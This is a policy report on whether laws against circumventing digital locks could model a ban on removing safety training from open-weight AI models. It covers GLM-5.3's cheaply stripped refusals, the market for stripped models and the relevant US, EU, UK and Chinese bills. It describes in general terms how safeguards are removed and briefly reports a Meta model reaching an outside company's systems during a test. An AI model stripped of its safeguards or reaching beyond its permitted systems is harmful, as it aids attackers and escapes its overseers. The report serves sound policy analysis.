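# Anti-circumvention law as a model for banning the removal of safeguards from open-weight AI models

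## What are AI safeguards, and what could a law against removing them forbid?

An anti-circumvention rule forbids defeating a protection built into a product, rather than the harm that may follow. Copyright law has such a rule for the digital locks on films and software, and clean-air law has one for vehicle emissions controls. Gun law and medical device law restrict some alterations for comparable reasons. AI models now have protections too, because developers train them to refuse requests for help with things like bombs or cyberattacks. With some models, anyone who downloads a copy can remove that protection, and thousands of altered copies are in circulation. Whether a legislature could sensibly forbid this with a law modeled on the older ones depends on what exactly people remove and who takes part in removing it.

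### Weights, and who holds them

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. These start out random, and during training a program runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts them to improve its output. When a user types a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations and turns the result back into words. The weights contain both the model's knowledge and the way it responds, with no separate rulebook for either, so anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power to run it has the whole model.

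Most users never handle that file. Someone who uses ChatGPT sends text to computers that OpenAI controls and gets text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which the British government commissioned to survey the science, describes a spectrum of access. It ranges from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all released without restriction. Many models that people loosely call "open source" are not fully open, because the developer keeps the training data private or attaches conditions to the licence.

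Developers and users have good reasons to want open weights. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and publishing its weights lets people without that money build on it. Bengio and colleagues note that downstream developers can adapt open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. An organisation with confidential records can run the model on its own machines without sending data to a third party. Outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

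Publication is also permanent. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported that the French start-up Mistral released its first public model in 2023 by posting a file-sharing link on Twitter. File-sharing of this kind needs no central store, since the people who download a file also pass it on to others. A model host, a website that stores models for others to download, can take a model down. That puts off many casual users, but people who saved a copy can still upload it somewhere else. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot fix a fault for every user at once, as the developer of a closed model can, and can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

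### Safeguards and their removal

A safeguard is a feature meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and developers add safeguards at several points. They may filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They may give the model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They may also run separate programs alongside the finished model to screen users' requests, check the model's answers or detect suspicious patterns of use.

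GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, shows what happens to these layers when a model's weights are released. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that month that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the controls because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai can run all the layers together on its own computers. A person who downloads the weights receives the safety training, which is part of the weights, but decides whether to run any screening or monitoring, and can also alter the training by changing the weights.

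*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, relying on an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. That analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reported that simple techniques, including altering the weights, defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) gives the scores on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The original GLM-5.3 scored about 90% on each, while the stripped version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic found no significant loss of ability in the stripped version.

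That last finding matters because a stripped model would be little cause for concern if it had also lost its abilities. GLM-5.3 is very capable. Vonk reports that it built a complete working attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release to the public because of its hacking ability, did so in 56 of 410.

Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells access to closed models, which compete with open ones. Wright places Anthropic's warning within a long-running industry dispute. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, published a letter defending open weights. Meta, Microsoft and the model host Hugging Face endorsed it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Huang argued that open models are easier to make safe because more people can inspect them. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, having since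 announced that it will buy Hugging Face. These interests don't undermine the test scores, but they are a reason to be careful with what each company concludes from them.

### Stripped models in 2026

A stripped model is one whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) reports NPR's count of more than 6,000 of them on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The count covers only models altered by one popular method, so the full number was higher. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior specialist at a leading laboratory and now takes an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, but it covers a wider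 set of labels, so the two figures do not show how fast the total grew over the early summer. Neither figure measures how many people use the models or for what, because open-weight models run on users' own machines, where the developers cannot see how they are used.

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals and began selling access to the modified model around the start of September 2026. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no", though a spokesperson said its models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. In this report's terms, Abliteration is an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers for customers. Its customers don't need to remove refusals themselves or own hardware that could run so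 large a model.

The company argues that defenders need such a model. A security team has to write an attack to learn how an attacker would break in, and mainstream models often refuse to help. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* quotes the co-founder as wanting to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating bad actors. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security testers, content moderation teams, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors as intended customers, and offers them a system for setting their own rules on what the model may answer.

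This argument has some merit. In July 2026 Hugging Face came under attack and turned to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, after a commercial model had refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). But the episode is better evidence for the value of open-weight models than for the value of removing their safeguards. SC Media reports that some security firms value Abliteration's service for advanced testing, while others prefer to adapt existing models. The weakest part of the company's position is that it had no robust check on who its customers were at launch, so attackers could use a service justified by defenders' needs on much the same terms.

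In a pilot test announced in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put questions drawn from real terrorist uses to 27 leading models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two of the models had been stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model opened with a refusal but then supplied the content.

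Each test in the pilot was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the questions covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has catalogued. The organisation therefore treats its results as a minimum. This is fair for models with working safeguards, which a persistent user can often get past, but it hardly applies to a model that already complies every time. The pilot also tested only two stripped models, and it measured only whether models complied, so a model that agreed to everything could still have given useless answers.

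The results on ordinary models may be more awkward for a legislator. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, and most of the 27 models had not had their safeguards removed. Presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. A law against removing safeguards would protect safeguards that already fail some of the time, though there is still a large difference between a model that refuses more than half the time and one that almost never does.

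### Four things a rule can target

Suppose electric bicycles must cut their motors at 25 kilometres an hour, and a small program in each bicycle enforces the limit. Some riders would like to go faster. A law meant to keep the limiter working can target four different things.

A ban on the act forbids the rider from disabling the limiter. A ban on tools and services forbids a shop from selling a device that disables it or from disabling it for a fee. A ban on the altered product forbids people from selling, owning or riding a bicycle with a disabled limiter, no matter who disabled it. A duty on the maker requires the manufacturer to build a limiter that is hard to disable.

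Each of these has a counterpart for open-weight models and applies to different people. The ban on the act covers anyone who changes the weights, whether a hobbyist at home, a university researcher or an engineer at Abliteration. The ban on tools and services covers people who publish software that automates the removal of safeguards, and consultants who remove them for clients. A narrow ban on the altered product covers those who supply stripped models to others, such as uploaders, model hosts and inference providers, while the widest version also covers a private person with a copy on a laptop. The duty on the maker applies to developers such as Z.ai, Meta or OpenAI.

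The choice of ban affects whom the law reaches. If someone abroad strips a model's safeguards and uploads it, a domestic ban on removal may never reach that person, but a ban on supplying the altered model would still bind a domestic host. A customer of Abliteration has removed no safeguard and holds no stripped file, so most versions of the first three bans would reach only the company. Those three bans also apply only if there is a protection to defeat. The 2023 Mistral model was released "unmoderated", as 404 Media described it, so nobody had to strip it. If a law punished removal but did not require developers to install safeguards, a developer could keep its users from breaking the law by installing none.

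Disabling a bicycle's speed limiter alters one bicycle, whereas someone who strips a model's safeguards and uploads the file removes them for everyone who downloads it. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between doing so and offering the finished product to everyone. This is a reason for a law to focus more on supplying stripped models than on stripping them. Tech Against Terrorism similarly calls for intervention where models are distributed, as well as where developers evaluate them, and says it does not want a ban on open models.

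### Why forbid the removal when the harm is already a crime?

Building a bomb and breaking into a company's network are already crimes, with or without AI, just as knocking down a pedestrian with an electric bicycle is an offence whether or not its speed limiter was working. A ban on removing safeguards therefore needs some justification beyond the harm that might follow.

Part of the justification for such a law is that criminal law mostly acts after the event, which is too late for a mass-casualty attack. Another part is that authorities can detect the distribution of models without safeguards more easily than their misuse. Nobody can watch what a person asks a model on a private computer, but people who distribute these models usually advertise them on public sites, under labels that make them easy to find.

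The law on accomplices also leaves a gap in responsibility, because it generally requires that the helper knew of the crime or meant to assist it. Someone who uploads a model stripped of its safeguards for anyone to use has no particular crime in mind, and will usually never learn who downloaded it. Bengio and colleagues observe that it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. A removal ban would settle part of that question in advance by making whoever removed the safeguards legally responsible for removing them.

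The objection is that the ban would mostly burden the wrong people. Someone prepared to commit murder will not be deterred by a lesser offence of altering software. The people who would obey the ban are security testers, police units that simulate attacks, and users tired of refusals to harmless questions. One developer of removal software told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools", and complained that a handful of companies decide what everybody else may ask. On this view, the state should punish crimes committed with AI models rather than ban the removal of their safeguards.

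The evidence of actual harm is not yet conclusive. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. But a month is a short time, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran in private. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which people used AI as an assistant in terrorism or mass violence. Those cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the total does not separate models whose safeguards had been removed from ordinary chatbots that complied with a cleverly worded request.

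The objection is strongest against a ban on the private removal of safeguards. Such a ban would add little to existing criminal law, be hard to police, and fall on curious people as well as dangerous ones. The objection is much weaker against a ban on businesses and websites supplying stripped models to strangers. These suppliers commit no later crime for existing law to punish, they can be found and have revenue to lose, and a rule could quickly change what they do. But legitimate defenders would also get stripped models from these suppliers, so a ban on supply would hinder them too unless it exempted them.

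## Which AI laws and bills already deal with removed safeguards?

No country appears to have a general ban on removing safeguards from AI models, and none of the main American bills of 2026 would clearly create one. The closest rules are narrower. China and California protect the labels that AI systems put on their output, and Britain and the European Union have acted against systems that produce sexual abuse images. A larger group of bills puts duties on developers before release but mostly doesn't cover people who later remove a model's safeguards.

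### Labels on AI-generated content

China's labelling measures come closest to a true anti-circumvention rule. In force since September 2025, they require companies that offer generative AI to label its output with a notice that people can see or hear and a machine-readable label in the file's metadata. Article 10 forbids any organisation or individual to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal these labels, or to supply tools or services for doing so.

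The word "maliciously" presumably exempts someone who crops a caption out of a picture for harmless reasons. A more serious limit is that the label belongs to the output, not the model. Someone who alters an open-weight image model so that it never adds a label has deleted nothing, because the pictures never had labels. If they offer the altered model to the public as a service, they may well breach the provider's own duty to label. But Article 10 seems to have been written for edited files, and its wording is a poor fit for a private user with altered weights.

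California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, deals with altered systems more directly. It requires developers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create. As far as is technically feasible, the disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". A developer that licenses its system must also require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to add the disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it is "no longer capable" of doing so, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

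SB 942 prohibits a licensee from continuing to use a modified system after the developer has revoked the licence, but it does not make the modification itself an offence. The Act therefore works as a ban on using the altered product that a private company has to trigger. This is workable when the licensee is an identified business customer under contract, but much less so for open weights, because the developer rarely knows who has downloaded a copy, let alone what they did to it.

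It has also set off a dispute about open licences. Another California bill, SB 1000, proposed amendments in 2026 that would still have required developers to revoke licences when downstream users failed to meet certain obligations. The code-hosting company GitHub objected, along with Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They pointed out that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, and that developers rely on this when they build on one another's work. Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free-software licences, accused the companies of "purposely misunderstanding" such licences to oppose a law they disliked. It noted that none of the companies releases a complete generative system under an open-source licence anyway. The General Public License, the strictest of the common licences, also already has clauses for cases where a legal duty conflicts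 with the licence.

The Conservancy's argument has merit but is not conclusive. Those clauses require a person who cannot satisfy both the law and the licence to stop distributing the software. They do not let the original developer cancel a third party's permission because a label is missing. Some licences widely used for model weights, such as Apache 2.0, are expressly irrevocable. A developer could write a revocable licence for its next model, but revoking it would end the permission without removing the file from anyone who already has it.

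AB 853, which California passed in 2025 to amend the Act, avoids this difficulty by regulating the host. From January 2027, a website that offers the weights or code of generative systems for download in California may not knowingly make available a system that lacks the required disclosures. This bans supplying an altered system, and it also covers systems that never had disclosures, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by leaving them out. How a host would find out that a system lacks disclosures is a question of enforcement. AB 853 also contains a narrow ban on removal itself, under which large online platforms may not knowingly strip data about a file's origin from what users upload.

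All of these rules protect labels showing where a picture or recording came from, and none protects a model's refusal to answer. Someone who removes a language model's refusals so that it will explain how to make a nerve agent breaks no labelling rule, as long as the model's answers carry any label the law requires.

### Systems that make sexual abuse images

The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers anything "made or adapted" for creating such images. The ban therefore applies to altering a model for this purpose, supplying the altered model and even keeping it privately on a laptop, which is as broad as a ban on the altered product can be.

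The offence depends on why someone altered the model. Someone who removes an image model's filters to make adult nudes has not adapted it for creating abuse images, even if it can now produce them. Prosecutors have to prove the purpose of the alteration, which is easiest when someone fine-tuned the model on abuse images. The breadth of the offence also created a problem for people who test whether models can produce such images, and in November 2025 the government proposed a way to authorise AI developers and child-protection charities to do this testing.

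In 2026 the European Union added a ban on "nudification" systems to its AI Act, which has applied since 2 December. The ban covers systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse images. The European Parliament's negotiating position exempted systems with effective measures to stop users from making such images. Such an exemption gives safeguards legal weight without any rule about removal, because a supplier can't claim it after removing the measures or if it never included them.

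Legislators could write these bans broadly because the forbidden output is easy to describe and, in the case of child abuse images, has no lawful use. Most of what language models refuse to produce is harder to define or has lawful uses. Security teams, for example, need attack code, so a ban on models "adapted" to write it would affect them as well as criminals.

### When altering a model brings a developer's duties

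Another way to regulate people who alter models is to treat them as developers. The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and, for the most capable models, to assess risks and report serious incidents. If a person who modifies someone else's model became its provider, they would have to meet those duties for what they had changed. It would then be hard to lawfully remove the safeguards from a very capable model and publish the result, although no article of the Act mentions removing safeguards.

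Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with $90 million worth of computing, that would be roughly $30 million, whereas removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200.

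The numerical test therefore misses almost every model whose safeguards have been removed. The Commission wanted to spare the thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and computing power is a fair guide to how much new ability someone has added to a model, though a poor one to how much protection they have removed. Because the Commission called the test indicative, it could argue that a modification that used little computing power had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but nobody altering a model today could confidently predict whether it would.

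The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, defines a developer more broadly, as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. It would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before deployment, which includes open-source release. Someone who removed the safeguards from such a system and uploaded it could therefore be a developer deploying without evaluation.

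This may be the closest a federal proposal has come to a rule against models with their safeguards removed, and it works by requiring approval before release. Much would depend on how courts read the word "substantially". Removing refusals changes very little of what a model knows but much of how it behaves, so a court could reasonably find the change substantial or not. The definition also covers whoever "owns" a system, which could include people who have modified nothing.

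### California's attempt to make developers plan for removal

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) is one of the few bills to mention safeguard removal explicitly. It defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities, including "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model". The bill required the original developer to plan for such changes but did not prohibit anyone from making them.

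The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure and described in detail how that procedure assessed the risks of post-training modifications. The developer also had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If either posed such a risk, the developer could not release the model.

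This rule was demanding for open-weight developers. A safeguard that anyone can remove for a small sum does little to reduce the risk from derivatives, so the developer would in effect have had to show that the model was acceptably safe without it. The bill's duties to prevent unsafe modifications and to be able to shut a model down were less demanding, because they applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer", which excludes copies on other people's computers.

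The bill placed almost no duties on an outsider who stripped a model of its safeguards. A person who fine-tuned someone else's model became a developer only by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations at a cost of more than $10 million, which is more than 8,000 times what it cost to strip GLM-5.3. The bill's definition of a derivative also depended on how a copy was modified. It included copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, whatever the cost, but seemed to include copies fine-tuned below the computing threshold only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a model stripped by editing its weights directly would have been a derivative, while one stripped by cheap fine-tuning might not have been, even if the two behaved identically. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and a court might have read the clause more sensibly.

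Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. He did not reject regulation altogether. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) quotes him as agreeing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The next year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 does not ban the removal of safeguards, and it omits SB 1047's prohibition on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

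### Federal review before release

The first federal step was a voluntary review of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in early June that President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up these reviews. They apparently did not extend to open-weight models, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), but this is uncertain because the administration had kept the details of the programme secret.

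Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exclusion makes no sense. Meta had disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and it planned to release the weights of the next version. MacCarthy asks why the version anybody can download should get less testing than the one Meta keeps on its own computers.

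MacCarthy argues that the possibility of removing safeguards is no reason to leave them out, and that people can remove them from closed models too, by fine-tuning the models or by training another model on their answers. This is a reply to the usual objection that testing an open model is pointless because the people to worry about will remove its safeguards first. MacCarthy acknowledges the risk, citing Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who told a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed that he wanted to start a global pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered.

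His conclusion is better than this argument for it. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model usually does so through the developer's own service, where the developer can screen the training data and close the account. No one can do that with downloaded weights. The stronger reply to the objection is that a reviewer can test the model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic did this with GLM-5.3, and SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the same thing. If the model is tolerable without its removable safeguards, they matter less. If it is not, the government has to decide whether to allow the release at all, and a later ban on removal is a weak substitute for that decision.

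MacCarthy would accept this consequence and wants a ban on models that fail, enforced against hosts such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. He concedes that the ban would not reach facilities and users abroad, and looks to agreements with other governments, above all China, to cover them. His proposal would ban supplying a model that fails, whether or not anyone had altered it.

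The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, would require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The bill was referred to House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

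The July text addresses later changes to a model in several places, nearly all of which concern changes by the developer. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and releasing the weights is one of the examples. A developer that published a previously closed model could therefore not rely on the old assessment. "Deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify, so the new assessment should arguably cover the risks of foreseeable changes by others. The security requirements cover only "nonpublic" weights.

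The bill is less clear about somebody who fine-tunes another company's model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) leaves out the reference to the developer and counts the original training run together with "any subsequent substantial modification". Under either wording, a frontier model with its safeguards removed would still be a frontier model, since the original run alone exceeds the threshold. But the person who removed the safeguards has probably not "trained" the model in the bill's sense. Even if they had, the framework duties begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A hobbyist falls far below those figures, and a start-up like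 Abliteration almost certainly does too.

By December 2026 there were three serious bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare a revised FRONTIER Act with the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican had published as a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. They differ in how:

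| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Require a licence before any advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards and block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

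Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing, which suggests that the voluntary review of June had become much less voluntary.

All three bills act on developers and on release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement promises safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", but mentions no duty on people who alter a model after release. An emergency order would work well against a closed model, because its developer can switch it off, but it would come too late to stop anyone who already had a copy of published weights.

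SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems to fit a model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company. It fits a model whose safeguards have been removed less well, because the usual worry is that such a model will do what its user intends.

A separate Senate proposal could affect more directly how developers build safeguards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. A court could read such a duty as requiring safeguards that are hard to remove, if techniques for building them exist. The draft would also override state AI laws, and a House draft in June would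 have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Either might have stopped a state from trying a removal ban, depending on how Congress worded it. The three December bills leave stronger state laws in place.

### The quarrel over open weights

Much of this legislation took shape during an argument about open-weight models themselves. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang responded on 24 July with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first and more than 250 by September. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and Microsoft's later copy of the letter also lists Amazon and the chip-maker AMD.

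The signatories argue that open weights widen access, increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and give defenders models as capable as the attackers'. They admit that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights and should prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

The letter does not address a ban on removing safeguards. Such a ban would leave developers free to publish, so a signatory could support it without contradicting the letter. Nvidia itself listed "attempts to weaken safeguards" among the misuses of open models in a comment to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but insisted that such risks are not unique to open systems. However, the letter also treats the freedom to modify a model as a large part of the model's value, and a broad ban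 would restrict that freedom. The demand for demonstrated harm would also be hard to meet, because little public evidence links models with removed safeguards to attacks.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that train models on a rival's answers on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

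Amodei agreed with the signatories about access and competition but not about safety. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to organise. He thinks safeguards are very difficult to apply to open models, though he mentions research on training methods that might improve them. He does not propose banning the removal of safeguards, and his remark about bad actors would also count against such a ban, at least for private users.

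Anthropic drew opposite criticisms. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. The technology writer Mike Masnick made the same charge in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), whose headline went on to say that it "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He also pointed out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. In October, after a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked, the complaint was that the company wanted too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably an obstacle to stopping a dangerous release.

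Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban on open weights depends on whether testers remove a model's safeguards first, which Amodei's reply doesn't specify. If testers leave the safeguards on, an open model can pass and have them removed the next day. If testers take them off, the most capable open models may fail however carefully their developers trained them. Masnick's charge has some force for those models, but none for the great majority, which are not capable enough to be dangerous with or without safeguards. The same choice arises in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), which proposes that leading laboratories get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security and, in return, publish capable open-weight models on a schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

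*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) argues that legal duties should follow what a person knows and controls, which is a more useful principle for a removal ban. Its main example is a California law of 2025 that required operating systems to collect users' ages. Volunteer projects often have no user accounts, and legislators agreed to exempt software whose licence lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it.

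That exemption would defeat a rule about open-weight models, because many of them come with exactly such a licence, but the principle behind it could still apply. The original developer neither knows nor controls what strangers do to their copies. The person who removes a model's safeguards knows what they have done, and a company that sells access to the modified model has both knowledge and control of it. Under Slater's test, that person and that company should carry the duty, but the federal proposals barely cover them, except for the 2025 bill on risk evaluation.

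## How does copyright law ban the breaking of digital locks?

The bills of 2026 mostly leave alone people who remove safeguards, but copyright law has prohibited people from breaking digital locks since Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998. Section 1201 of the Act forbids breaking the lock on a film, song or program, and supplying the means to do so. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit said Congress feared that digital copies spread too fast for ordinary copyright enforcement and wanted to stop piracy before any copying took place. The case for banning the removal of AI safeguards rests partly on the same reasoning.

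### Locks and tools

Section 1201, reproduced in full in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, covers two kinds of digital lock. An access control keeps a person from reaching a work at all. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives the example of the password on a music streaming service. A copy control lets a person watch or listen to a work but not copy it. The section bans breaking access controls but not breaking copy controls, and it bans making or supplying tools for breaking either kind.

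Congress left that gap on purpose. Copying is sometimes lawful as fair use, which lets people copy from a work without permission for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* explains that Congress did not want to give copyright owners an indirect way to prevent such copying. Anyone whose copying is not fair use is still liable for ordinary infringement.

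A person circumvents an access control by decrypting a work, or by doing anything else to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the control, without the copyright owner's authority. Outside the exceptions, the person's motive does not matter, and the ban applies even if nobody copies the work afterwards. It covers only a control that "effectively controls access" to the work, meaning one that ordinarily requires "information, or a process or a treatment", applied with the owner's authority, before anyone can reach the work. A disc that plays only in a machine holding a secret key fits this definition well.

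A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
- It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention.
- The seller, or someone working with the seller, markets it for circumvention.

A general video editor that a skilled user could adapt to break a lock would probably meet none of the tests. It would meet the third test if its maker advertised it as a way to copy locked discs. The rule covers services and components as well as finished products, and it applies to people who make, import, offer or provide them, but not to people who merely own them.

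Section 1201 therefore bans both the act of circumvention and the tools and services for it. It does not ban the altered product, and copyright law hardly needs it to, because a person who decrypts a film and uploads it infringes copyright by uploading it. No comparable rule exists for AI models. If a legislature copied section 1201 and changed "work" to "model", a person who stripped a model's safeguards and uploaded the result could be liable for the stripping but perhaps not for the upload. The stripped model is not obviously a circumvention tool either, since it has no safeguard left to defeat. Suppliers of stripped models might therefore fall outside the law unless they had also done the stripping.

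The neighbouring section 1202 is a better starting point for a rule about supply. It protects information that identifies a work's author, owner or terms of use. It forbids people to remove that information or to distribute copies knowing that someone else has removed it. Either act is a violation only if the person knows, or in a civil case has good reason to know, that it will help or conceal infringement. A similar rule for AI could apply to a host that knowingly offered a model whose safeguards had been removed, regardless of who removed them.

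Section 1201 does not generally require electronics manufacturers to design their products to respond to any particular lock. It makes an exception for analogue video recorders, which had to work with a copy-control technology named in the statute. In return, Congress limited the broadcasts and recordings to which copyright owners could apply that technology. Congress could impose this requirement because it could describe a specific technology that already worked.

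### Penalties and permanent exceptions

Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A court can order the defendant to stop, have the offending devices destroyed, and award either the plaintiff's actual losses plus the defendant's profits or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act or device. It can triple the award against a person who offends again within three years, and reduce it against someone who had no reason to know they were breaking the law. Violations are crimes only when the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty for a first offence is five years in prison and a fine of $500,000, and both double for later offences.

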